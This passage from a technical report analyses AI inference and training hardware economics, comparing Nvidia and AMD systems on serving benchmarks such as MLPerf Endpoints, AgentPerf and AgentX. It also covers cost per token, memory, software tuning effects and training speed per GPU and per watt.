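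Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, then fitted the cost against time while holding the score constant. Counting all the tokens matters because reasoning models can have a low price per token and still cost more per answer. Among models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. The 90% intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 for the mathematics problems.

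To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so providers compete to serve them, and changes in profit margins should affect their prices less. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. After removing hardware gains, the researchers attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. They treated Rahman's 30% as a yearly fall in cost and divided by 1.43. But the 30% is a rise in performance per dollar, which lowers cost by only 23%, so the divisor should be 1.3, which leaves a factor of 3.5. Using Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% leaves 3.1, and algorithms remain the largest cause in all three calculations.

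The 13-fold decline already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by growth in FLOP/s per dollar counts the hardware gain twice. Measured cost per token is a different quantity, since it reflects savings from better serving software but not the gain from a smaller model reaching the same score.

Users can spend more on each task even as a given level of capability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models that generate more tokens. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference. A forecast of what a fixed hardware budget can do therefore depends on whether users keep running the same tasks on cheaper models or move to the newest ones.

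## Serving benchmarks on whole systems

A serving benchmark loads a model onto a system, sends it requests and counts the tokens it produces. This is the most direct way to measure how much work the system can do, and it captures the combined effect of arithmetic, memory, links and software. The results vary much more than specifications do. The GB300 has 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of the H100 or the H200, but published serving tests put it anywhere from about 5 to 80 times ahead of the H200.

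### Total output and speed per user

A benchmark client is a program that imitates users. It keeps a fixed number of requests open and sends a new one whenever the system finishes a reply. For each request, it records the time to the first token, which covers queueing and prefill, and how fast the remaining tokens arrive. The tester then repeats the run with more requests open.

MLPerf Endpoints is a benchmark of this type from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its client contacts the model over a network, as a customer's software would, so it works equally well on a company's own racks and on a rented cloud service (MLCommons, 2026). The next table shows three results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports the results for 5 and 1,536 requests. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin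 Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports the result for 1,024 requests, which it cites from MLCommons' results site and marks as provisional. That run used 32 GPUs and Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights.

| Requests open at once | Total output, tokens per second | Output divided by requests | 90% of first tokens arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 4.7 seconds |
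| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

As in the decode example in the first section, extra requests raise total output because they share each read of the model's weights. They also make each step longer, so each user's tokens arrive more slowly. Going from 5 requests to 1,536 multiplies total output by 61 and cuts each user's token rate to a fifth. Near the limit, going from 1,024 to 1,536 requests raises total output by only 18% and doubles the wait for the first token.

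A serving result is therefore a curve of total output against speed per user, and a headline figure is one point on it. At 48,929 tokens per second, one request in ten waits more than nine seconds for its first token. That might suit overnight batch work, but it would annoy someone using a coding assistant. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every latency target. Goodput can fall while total output is still rising, because the system accepts more requests than it can finish in time.

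MLCommons lets companies change their settings for every point, for example by dividing the model differently among the GPUs, so neighbouring points can come from different configurations. It draws the curve as steps between measured points because a smooth line can show speeds that no configuration reaches. Speed per user also depends on how it is defined. Dividing output by requests gives 40 tokens per second for the 1,024-request run, but Koparkar's figure is 50.4, presumably because it averages the speeds of individual replies.

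### Agents per GPU and per megawatt

A tester can also fix the speed per user and measure how many users the system can serve. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, does this in AgentPerf. According to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the company recorded AI agents fixing problems in public code repositories, and its benchmark client replays those sessions. A session can have 200 turns. Requests range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000, and most replies are short. Each turn repeats the session's history, so a system that has kept its key-value cache from earlier turns can skip most of the prefill.

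For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights, Artificial Analysis set three tiers of service:

| Tier | Three-quarters of requests run at this speed or faster | 95% of first tokens arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

The tester doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches between the last success and the first failure for the largest number the system can sustain. Companies may use the techniques they use in production, including cache reuse, as long as the answers pass an accuracy check.

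The results in the first two rows of the next table come from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The other rows follow from those results and the power figures in the section on power ratings.

| | H200 | GB300 | GB300 ÷ H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per GPU | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt, measured GPU power | 2,600 | 61,400 | 24 |
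| Implied watts per GPU | 538 | 936 | 1.7 |
| Agents per megawatt, rated GPU power | 2,000 | 41,100 | 21 |
| Agents per megawatt, server or rack power | 1,100 | 30,700 | 28 |

Both published ratios come from one test. Artificial Analysis finds the largest number of agents a system can serve, then divides it once by the number of GPUs and once by the power they drew. Each GB300 drew 1.74 times as much power as an H200, so a 41-fold gain per GPU becomes a 24-fold gain per megawatt. The measured power covers the GPU and its memory, but not CPUs, networking or cooling. Including the rest of the server or rack would raise the gain per megawatt to about 28-fold, if an H200 server needs as much power as an H100 server.

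These figures almost certainly describe the slowest tier. At 180 tokens per second each, 57.5 agents would need over 10,000 output tokens per second from each GPU, roughly eight times the highest output SemiAnalysis measured on a GB300 with the same model in May 2026. At 20 tokens per second each, they would need 1,150, close to that measurement. Nvidia gives its figure of up to 20 times the H200's agents per megawatt for tier 3, so either that figure refers to a different result or Nvidia numbers the tiers differently.

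Memory explains much of the 41-fold gain. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 41 gigabytes per GPU for the agents' caches. A GB300 NVL72 that held a single copy of the weights would have 277 gigabytes per GPU left, almost seven times as much. In practice operators run several copies, so the advantage is smaller. The rest of the gain comes from faster memory and links, 4-bit arithmetic and tuning. Nvidia supplied the GB300's configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's and warns that the H200 may have more room to improve.

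### How extra memory can outweigh its cost

The hardware differences between the GB300 and the GB200 are much smaller. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by SemiAnalysis, lists the same memory bandwidth, links and 8-bit speed for both, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed. SemiAnalysis puts total cost of ownership at $2.65 per GPU-hour for the GB300 and $2.21 for the GB200, a difference of 20%. If output rose in proportion to 4-bit speed or memory, the GB300 would produce 1.25 times as much per dollar as the GB200 (1.5 ÷ 1.2). If memory bandwidth were the limit, it would produce 0.83 times as much.

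On 22 May 2026, SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on both racks with the same serving software and requests of about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Output here counts both input and output tokens.

| Speed per user, tokens per second | GB200, tokens per second per GPU | GB300, tokens per second per GPU | Gain per GPU | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,835 | 10,608 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
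| 20 | 7,283 | 9,401 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| 22 | 5,650 | 8,562 | 1.52 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 2,846 | 7,208 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| 27 | 2,189 | 6,182 | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| 32 | 1,661 | 3,570 | 2.15 | 1.76 |

At the slow end of the curve, where total output is highest, the GB300 is worth almost exactly its extra cost. In the middle, it is worth far more than its specifications suggest.

The explanation starts with how much memory the weights leave free. Eight GB200s have 1,536 gigabytes and eight GB300s have 2,304. The weights take up 800 gigabytes, leaving 736 and 1,504, so 50% more memory gives about twice as much room for users' caches. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, observed this with the same model on eight-GPU servers, where a B200 server held the caches for 22 million tokens and a B300 server held 43 million. Four GB200s would have only 768 gigabytes, too little for the weights, while four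 GB300s would have 1,152, which is enough.

More room for caches allows more simultaneous requests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs many of them to use its GPUs well. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts. In each of these layers, a token uses only 6 of 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Each of the 384 therefore receives, on average, one token for every 64 requests in the batch. Each time the GPU reads an expert's weights from memory, it processes about 8 tokens if the batch has 512 requests and about 48 if it has 3,072.

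Operators can improve this further by spreading the experts over more GPUs. If four GPUs share the 384 experts, each stores 96 per layer, but if 16 share them, each stores only 24 and has more memory left for caches. Each GPU then reads only its own experts and processes the tokens that all the other GPUs send it. However, the GPUs have to exchange data before and after every layer of experts, hundreds of times per token. A GB300's fast links carry 900 gigabytes per second, so much of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are calculating. The GPUs would spend much of their time waiting if they used the ordinary network, which is 18 times slower.

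Both racks have the fast links, but the GB300 could combine them with larger batches. Its best configuration near 26 tokens per second per user handled 3,072 requests on 60 GPUs, or about 51 per GPU. It used 28 GPUs for prefill and 32 for decode, and spread the experts over groups of 16. The larger memory let the prefill GPUs work on bigger batches and keep the decode GPUs supplied. The GB200's configuration near 28 tokens per second handled 512 requests on 40 GPUs, or about 13 per GPU, and did not spread the experts.

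The peak of 2.31 is interpolated, because SemiAnalysis has no measured point at exactly 27 tokens per second for either rack. The GB300's nearest measured points are 6,812 tokens per GPU at 25.9 tokens per second per user, and 1,920 at 36.8. A buyer who insisted on at least 27 and counted only measured configurations would get 1,920 from the GB300 and 2,005 from the GB200, so the newer rack would produce less per GPU. It is safer to compare the GB300's point at 25.9 with the GB200's at 24.4, where the GB300 serves each user slightly faster and still produces 2.2 times as much per GPU, or 1.8 times as much per dollar. The excess over 1.25 is real, but its exact size depends on which points SemiAnalysis tested.

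Interpolation causes worse problems further along the curve. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists a 3.03x gain in output per dollar but a 1.45x gain in output. Since hourly costs differ by 20%, a 1.45x gain in output works out to only 1.21x per dollar. SemiAnalysis advises readers to treat that row as a rough indication.

SemiAnalysis attributes the GB200's weak middle range to its smaller memory. The test shows that nobody had a comparable GB200 configuration on that date, which a lack of tuning could also explain. In the later test on eight-GPU servers, Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 and B200 were quite similar per dollar and that the B300's extra memory mainly raised its maximum output.

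### AgentX and the size of the model

SemiAnalysis's tests are part of InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that it runs continuously on over 1,000 chips. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which uses recorded coding sessions instead of fixed-length requests. Quilici and colleagues recorded their own staff's work with AI agents and published 393 sessions. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and some requests reach nearly a million tokens. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts subagents, which send bursts of requests with fresh context.

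The published recordings preserve each request's length and timing and show which parts repeat earlier text, but the text is synthetic to protect the staff's privacy. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The small model's guesses would succeed unusually often or unusually rarely on synthetic text, so SemiAnalysis sets the success rate to one measured on real coding tasks. Each run starts with partly filled caches and lasts an hour. SemiAnalysis repeats it with different numbers of sessions to trace the curve, then divides output by total cost of ownership or by the power the operator must provide.

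Quilici and colleagues publish the per-dollar results, and Nvidia has calculated ratios per megawatt and per dollar from the same workload. These ratios differ greatly between models.

| Model and its size | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | B300 against H100, per dollar | 12 times |
| MiniMax M3, 432 billion | Eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers against GB200 and GB300 racks, per dollar | Servers ahead |
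| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | GB300 against H200, per megawatt | Up to 15 times (Nvidia) |
| The same | GB300 against H200, per dollar | Up to 10 times (Nvidia) |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | GB300 against H200, per megawatt | About 80 times (Nvidia) |

The Qwen3.5 result is the closest to the H100 and GB300 comparison because the B300 is the same Blackwell Ultra GPU in an eight-GPU server. The result shows a 12-fold gain per dollar, far above the 1.55-fold gain calculated for the GB300 from module prices and peak 8-bit speed.

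Much of the variation depends on whether the model fits on the older system. At 4 bits per weight, MiniMax M3 takes up 216 gigabytes and fits on a single B300, so its users gain little from 72 linked GPUs but still pay for the links. Software also limited the racks' performance on this model. Nobody had written well-tuned code for spreading it over many GPUs, and the program that assigns requests to GPUs could become a bottleneck. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes, more than an eight-GPU H200 server has, so its operators must split it between servers and send data over the slower network.

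Kimi K3's 80-fold ratio also reflects missing software. *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, another article from SemiAnalysis, reports that the H100 and H200 would need specially tuned code to run the model well, which nobody had written. The article attributes part of the gap between generations to engineers paying less attention to the older GPUs. DeepSeek's older R1 model ran well on the same GPUs for years because engineers kept improving the code for it.

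The ranking can also change along the curve for a single model. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive per dollar with the B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro when handling few simultaneous requests, at least with one common serving program. It fell behind at high output because it ran out of memory. On Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 NVL72 per dollar for replies that took 40 to 60 seconds, when each ran a particular serving program. At 50 tokens per second per user, though, SemiAnalysis reports 1,622 tokens per second per GPU for the MI355X in *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* and 4,579 for the GB200 in *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. The GB200 delivered 2.8 times as much per GPU and 2.4 times as much per dollar.

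These totals are not comparable with those in MLPerf Endpoints. In the Endpoints test of Kimi K3, the GB300 produced 46 tokens per second per GPU at a similar speed per user, a hundredth of the GB200's figure in AgentX. AgentX evidently also counts input tokens, including those the system reads from its cache. With 142,000 input tokens for every 444 output tokens, counting input can increase the total by a factor of 300.

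### Vera Rubin and the fast end of the curve

The figures for Nvidia's newest rack depend heavily on the chosen point on the curve, and most come from Nvidia. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that the Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and cuts the cost per token by a factor of 35. Nvidia measured this on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 30-fold gain is at 160 tokens per second per user. The developers of vLLM (2026), which is serving software, worked with Nvidia to compare Vera Rubin with the GB200 on AgentX at equal speed per user. The MLPerf Endpoints rows use the Kimi K3 runs that Nvidia (2026) describes, and the first row uses Nvidia's table of MLPerf Inference results.

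| Test | Speed required per user | Measured per | Vera Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference, DeepSeek-R1 | none | GPU | 1.75 times the GB300 |
| AgentX, vLLM | equal for both | GPU | 7.8 times the GB200 |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | at least 50 tokens per second | kilowatt | 11 times the GB300 |
| The same runs | at least 50 tokens per second | GPU | 28 times the GB300 |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 160 tokens per second | megawatt | up to 30 times the GB300 |

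The MLPerf Inference result comes from a test in which the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order, so both racks can use batches large enough to keep their GPUs busy. The 1.75-fold gain is well below the increase in peak speed, which is 3.5-fold at 8 bits and 2.3-fold at 4 bits by Nvidia's training figures.

Ratios grow at high speeds per user because every system has a maximum speed, even with only one user. As the required speed approaches the older system's maximum, that system can serve fewer users and its output per GPU falls towards zero, while the newer system, with a higher maximum, can still serve many. The ratio is undefined beyond the older system's limit and can become very large just below it. A figure introduced by "up to" usually comes from just below this limit. It describes a real advantage for someone who needs 160 tokens per second,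 but it would be a poor estimate for a service that runs at 30.

In the Endpoints runs, the GB300 served 48 requests on 48 GPUs at 56.2 tokens per second per user, while Vera Rubin served 1,024 on 32 GPUs at 50.4. At one request per GPU, the GB300 was far below its maximum output. MLCommons' step charts count only the GB300 runs that met the requirement of 50 tokens per second per user, so a run at 49 would not have counted even if its output had been much higher.

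The power figures in these runs also look inconsistent. Vera Rubin's 100.9 kilowatts work out to 3,150 watts per GPU, which is about each GPU's share of the full rack's estimated power. The GB300's 60 kilowatts work out to 1,250 watts per GPU, less than the GPU's own rating of 1,400. If the GB300 were instead counted at 1,875 watts per GPU, its share of its rack's rated power, Vera Rubin's gain per kilowatt would be 17 times instead of 11. Nvidia calls the figures "provisioned" power in its text and "operating" power in its footnote, and it may not have used the same definition for both racks.

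### Separating hardware from software

One objection to all these ratios is that they count programmers' work as improvement in the chip, since serving software improves quickly on unchanged hardware. Nvidia reports that the GB300 NVL72 produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens in MLPerf Inference as it had six months earlier, after tuning by the cloud company Nebius. Nvidia's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* reports that output on 24 GB200s roughly tripled when engineers separated prefill from decode, sent each request to a GPU that already held its cache, added speculative decoding and moved some caches to cheaper memory. The model, the number of GPUs and the replayed sessions stayed the same.

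Comparing a retuned system with an old result makes a software gain look like a hardware advance. In Nvidia's 2025 MLPerf Inference figures for DeepSeek-R1, the GB300 processed 2,907 tokens per second per GPU and the H200 processed 556, a ratio of 5.2. Applying Nvidia's later 2.7-fold software gain to the GB300 alone would raise the ratio to 14, although neither chip had changed. The Decoder makes a similar point about the 2026 results, in which Nvidia advertised that software gain and AMD advertised a 3.1-fold gain from a new chip.

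The most direct evidence for the objection comes from the start-up doubleAI, which used Maxwell, its AI model for speeding up code, to optimise how B200s serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a newer DeepSeek model. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM on the same GPUs. In AgentX, the tuned B200s also beat every published GB300 result on up to four GPUs. With 128 sessions open, each agent got its answers about twice as fast as with vLLM. doubleAI estimates that, at loads between 64 and 256 sessions, the B200s were within about 10% of the limit set by their arithmetic and memory.

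This shows that a threefold software gain can outweigh the difference between two closely related GPUs. It doesn't show that the B200 is as good as the GB300, because nobody had tuned the GB300 the same way. The limit of four GPUs also excludes the configurations in which a rack's links matter most.

doubleAI points out another difficulty with comparisons per GPU. When some GPUs do only prefill and others only decode, it says, the InferenceX site divides output by the decode GPUs alone, which inflates the result 1.4 to 2.5 times. The comparison of the GB300 and the GB200 in May appears to be free of this problem. Its single-user run on 16 GB200s, half of them for decode, lists 33 tokens per second per GPU, which is plausible only if SemiAnalysis counted all 16.

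A fair test would use the same model, accuracy requirement, recorded sessions and latency targets on both systems. It would count every GPU, measure power or cost at the same level, and use software from the same date. Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Running identical code favours the chip it was written for. Letting each side use its best code reflects what a buyer can get, but favours the company with more engineers. The most informative test would run old and new software on both old and new hardware, which for the B200 and the GB300 would mean letting Maxwell tune both.

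The distinction matters for forecasts because software improvements can also reach chips that companies already own. Suppose new software doubles output on every GPU, and a new chip then doubles it again. The new chip running new software produces four times as much as the old chip running old software. A forecaster who attributed the whole gain to the chip would overestimate the value of replacing old hardware and miss the doubled output of GPUs already installed. Quilici and colleagues count over 70 improvements to open-source serving software that came out of AgentX, and many of them are not specific to one chip.

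Some gains can't be divided in this way because they come from the hardware and software together. Spreading experts over 16 or 32 GPUs is a software technique, but it only helps on hardware with fast enough links. An H100 server can't do this across 32 GPUs without relying on the ordinary network. Engineers also have little reason to write such software before the hardware exists. In these cases, a test with identical software would understate what the new hardware makes possible.

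Storage outside the GPU can have a comparable effect. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which Nebius and the storage company WEKA gave a server with eight B300s a shared pool of flash memory for caches. Output per GPU-hour was 3.7 times what the server achieved with all caches in the GPUs' own memory, and the share of successful requests with a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the pool, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. A per-GPU forecast would have to assume some amount of this storage for each chip.

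### Short series and changing tests

Serving benchmarks are the best evidence of what a particular system can do for a particular kind of user. They show that memory capacity and the number of linked GPUs can matter more than peak speed for large models, but that the advantage of having more memory and linked GPUs can disappear for small ones. They can also be used to check calculated estimates, such as Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 has about 25 times the H100's inference capacity. But there isn't yet a long series of comparable results.

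Benchmark designers change their tests as fast as the models change. MLCommons showed the first version of MLPerf Endpoints in March 2026. CoreWeave, a cloud company, cites results from version 0.7 in July, run with DeepSeek-R1. Version 1.0 in November added coding and business workflows. Workato, which contributed the business workflows, describes over 900 sessions and a plan to test with Kimi K2.6, but the published results use Kimi K3. AgentPerf launched in June with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the chart in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* now shows V4.1 Flash. SemiAnalysis plans a new set of sessions for the next version of AgentX and will allow caches on flash drives. A higher score from one version to the next could therefore come from the chip, the software, the model or the rules.

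The choice of test can change a forecast by more than a factor of ten. Assuming for simplicity that the H100 serves models as well as the H200, the ratio of 5.2 from MLPerf Inference implies that output per GPU grew by 74% a year between the H100 in 2022 and the GB300 in 2025. The ratio of 41 from AgentPerf implies 3.4-fold growth a year. Over another four years, these rates would multiply output per GPU by 9 and by 142, respectively. Each rate is based on two chips and includes an unknown amount of software progress.

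Keeping one test fixed for many years would make its results comparable, but the workload would become less relevant. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which fit on a single H200 server even at 8 bits each, so a test based on it shows little of the benefit of a 72-GPU rack's links and memory. A test based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 2.4 times as large, shows much more. SemiAnalysis still keeps its results for requests of fixed length because they help track software on the same chips over time. For hardware forecasts, a testing organisation would need to run several model sizes on every generation and retune the old chips each time. That would be expensive, and vendors have little reason to spend engineers' time on chips they no longer sell.

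## Training speed measured on whole systems

Hardware gains are smaller in training than in serving. Nvidia reports that the GB300 NVL72 trains a large language model more than four times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation). In the previous section's serving tests, the GB300 was about 5 to 80 times ahead.

The difference arises because training is more like prefill than decode. A training step processes whole sequences at once, so the chip uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. With a 2,048-token sequence and two-byte weights, the forward pass performs about 2,048 operations per byte of weights. An H100 needs only about 295 operations per byte at 16-bit precision to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Training also doesn't keep users waiting for the next token, so operators don't have to trade total output against speed per user.

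### Whether the GB200 pays for itself

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, August 2025) compares the two systems. Its H100 results come from Nvidia's benchmark scripts, run on Nvidia's own cluster with up to 2,304 GPUs. The models were GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and three sizes of Llama 3. The GB200 comparison used two mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 (400 billion weights) and DeepSeek (670 billion).

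Training GPT-3 at 8 bits on H100s cost an estimated 54.2 cents per million tokens, assuming $1.42 per GPU-hour, which implies about 730 tokens per second per GPU. Estimated energy use was 2.46 joules per token, including networking and cooling, or about 1,800 watts per GPU. At 16 bits, each token took 3.63 joules, so 8-bit training used about a third less energy.

Including networking and storage, a large cloud company paid about $250,000 for an H100 server, or $31,000 per GPU, and $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, or $54,000 per GPU. After adding power and other running costs, Patel and Nishball put the GB200's total cost of ownership at 1.6 times the H100's, so a GB200 has to train at least 1.6 times as fast to break even. The July 2026 costs in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* give the same ratio, at $1.86 per GPU-hour for the GB200 and $1.17 for the H100. SemiAnalysis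 lists the GB300 at $2.31, so it has to train about twice as fast as the H100 to break even.

The GB200 passed that threshold in Nvidia's June 2025 benchmark results. It trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as Hopper, which works out to 1.4 times as much training per dollar. For serving, SemiAnalysis measured a 16-fold gain per dollar between the same two chips.

Reliability was a bigger problem than speed. Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on GB200 racks. The copper links between the 72 GPUs remained unreliable even after extensive testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. At 2.2 times the speed and 1.6 times the cost, the GB200 would lose its cost advantage if faults cut its productive hours by 28% relative to an H100 cluster.

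Nvidia recommends using fewer than all 18 of a rack's trays for a single job, so that one failure doesn't take the whole rack out of the run. Its largest GB200 run that June used 2,496 GPUs, 64 of the 72 in each of 39 racks. If an operator keeps the other eight in each rack as spares, dividing the run's speed by the number of GPUs in use overstates the speed per installed GPU by an eighth.

Companies have since run much larger jobs. The largest Blackwell entries in MLPerf Training, MLCommons' benchmark, grew from 2,496 GPUs in June 2025 to 5,120 that November and 8,192 in June 2026. In November 2026, Nvidia used 10,240 GPUs in GB300 racks, and Microsoft matched that number with GB200s, according to Koparkar. These runs show that thousands of GPUs can work together, but they are too short to show how often the GPUs fail. The 8,192-GPU run on DeepSeek-V3 lasted two minutes, so a fault that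 occurred once a day would almost certainly not have interrupted it.

### A year of software on the same H100s

Patel and Nishball also trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation at 16 bits rose from 34% to 54%. The next table converts these figures into usable compute per chip, per watt and per dollar.

| H100 training GPT-3 at 16 bits | January 2024 | December 2024 |
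|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 989 | 989 |
| Utilisation | 34% | 54% |
| Usable compute per chip, trillion operations per second | 336 | 534 |
| Usable compute per rated watt, trillion operations per second | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Usable compute per dollar at $1.42 an hour, quadrillion operations | 850 | 1,350 |

Patel and Nishball put the gain at 57%, slightly less than these rounded figures imply. Every specification-sheet series in the earlier sections would have been flat, since the chip, its power rating and the assumed hourly cost stayed the same. The gain per measured watt was probably smaller, because busier circuits draw more power.

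Nvidia's engineers achieved the improvement by writing faster code for multiplying matrices and freeing some of the GPU's cores from handling messages. The gain was smaller at 8 bits, from 29.5% to 39.5% of peak. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, but 8-bit training was only about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training with the December software.

A 57% gain in one year matches or exceeds most of the growth rates for peak speed per chip, but a forecaster can't extend it for long. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so after reaching 54% it can rise by at most another factor of 1.85. Llama 3 8B, which Patel and Nishball tested from November 2024 to April 2025, improved only slightly.

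New hardware starts the process again. In November 2025, the GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,088 trillion operations per second, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. By June 2026 it had reached 1,648 trillion, and utilisation had risen from 22% to 33% of the 8-bit peak.

Nvidia compares the June figure with 606 trillion from earlier GB200 tests and calls this a roughly threefold gain in one generation. The ratio is 2.7, and a factor of 1.5 comes from software improvements on the GB300. The remaining factor of 1.8 may also include software gains, because Nvidia doesn't compare the two chips on the same software version.

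The choice of training program has a similar effect. On the same GB300s, Nvidia's Megatron reached 1,648 trillion operations per second in mid-2026, compared with 1,197 trillion for TorchTitan and 1,025 trillion for JAX, two open-source alternatives. A team using JAX would get 38% less computing speed from the same hardware than one using Megatron.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. It is a better test of low-precision number formats than operations per second, because the measured time rises if a format slows learning. Speed per GPU is not an official MLPerf metric, so analysts have to calculate it, and they should compare it between systems with the same number of GPUs.

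Dividing a system's training speed by its number of GPUs can mislead. In *MLPerf Training v6.0*, the cloud company Lambda reports training GPT-OSS-20B in 96.5 minutes on a server with eight B200s and in 18.4 minutes on a rack with 72 GB300s. The rack was 5.2 times as fast with nine times as many GPUs, so the newer chip would look 42% slower per GPU. But the size of the job was fixed, and spreading it over more GPUs leaves each with less work and a larger share of its time spent communicating.

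The next table compares generations at equal GPU counts. The Hopper and GB200 results are from June 2025, and the GB300's gain over Hopper is from November 2025. The comparison of the GB300 with the GB200 comes from Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, and the Vera Rubin results come from Nvidia (2026). The speed-per-watt figures use the server and rack power from the section on power, because Nvidia's comparisons don't include power measurements for training.

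| Hardware and test | Training speed per GPU | Peak 8-bit speed | Highest TPP | Training speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to GB200, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.2 times | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hopper to GB200, three smaller tests | 2.25 to 2.64 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Hopper to GB300, Llama 3.1 405B | over 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | over 2.7 |
| GB200 to GB300, largest gain | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
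| GB300 to Vera Rubin, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin, six other tests | 1.4 to 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

The ratio of peak 8-bit speeds predicted the training speedup from Hopper to the GB200 well. The measured gains were within about 13% of that ratio, but far below the fourfold training gain Nvidia advertised.

After that step, 8-bit speed became a poor predictor of training speed. It didn't change between the GB200 and the GB300, but training became up to 1.6 times as fast. Nvidia attributes the speedup to more memory and a higher power limit. With more memory, each GPU can hold a larger part of the model, so it spends less time waiting for data from other GPUs.

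Training in 4-bit numbers also contributed. Nvidia introduced it to MLPerf in November 2025, keeping the last few steps of each run at 8 bits to protect accuracy. On Llama 3.1 405B, speed per Blackwell GPU rose 42% over the June result. Other software improvements account for some of that gain, so 4-bit training delivered well under half of the doubling in speed that its peak rate suggests.

Vera Rubin, by contrast, improved less in training speed than in peak throughput. Its 8-bit peak is 3.5 times the GB300's, but it trained DeepSeek-V3 only 1.9 times as fast (4.14 minutes against 8.03 on 1,024 GPUs) and gained less on the other tests. Per watt of rack power, it trained DeepSeek-V3 only 1.2 times as fast and was no faster than the GB300 on the other tests. For serving, Koparkar reports that the same racks gained more than tenfold per watt.

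The result per watt may change, because it depends on an outside estimate of 220 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin rack and on early software. If better software made the new rack 1.5 times as fast, as it did for the GB300, the new rack would train DeepSeek-V3 about 1.8 times as fast per watt as the GB300 does now.

TPP, taken in each chip's best format, comes closest to the measured gains across all these steps. It rises 8.8-fold from Hopper to Vera Rubin, while the measured gains multiply to roughly 6 to 8. This agreement is partly luck, because two errors partly offset each other. TPP misses the gain from the GB200's 4-bit mode, since doubling the speed while halving the bits leaves the score unchanged, but it also assumes peak speed, which new chips tend to fall short of.

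Memory also has some effect on training speed. In Nvidia's results, the H200 fine-tuned Llama 2 70B about 16% faster than the H100, which has the same peak compute speed but slower and smaller memory.

### How much the fast links add

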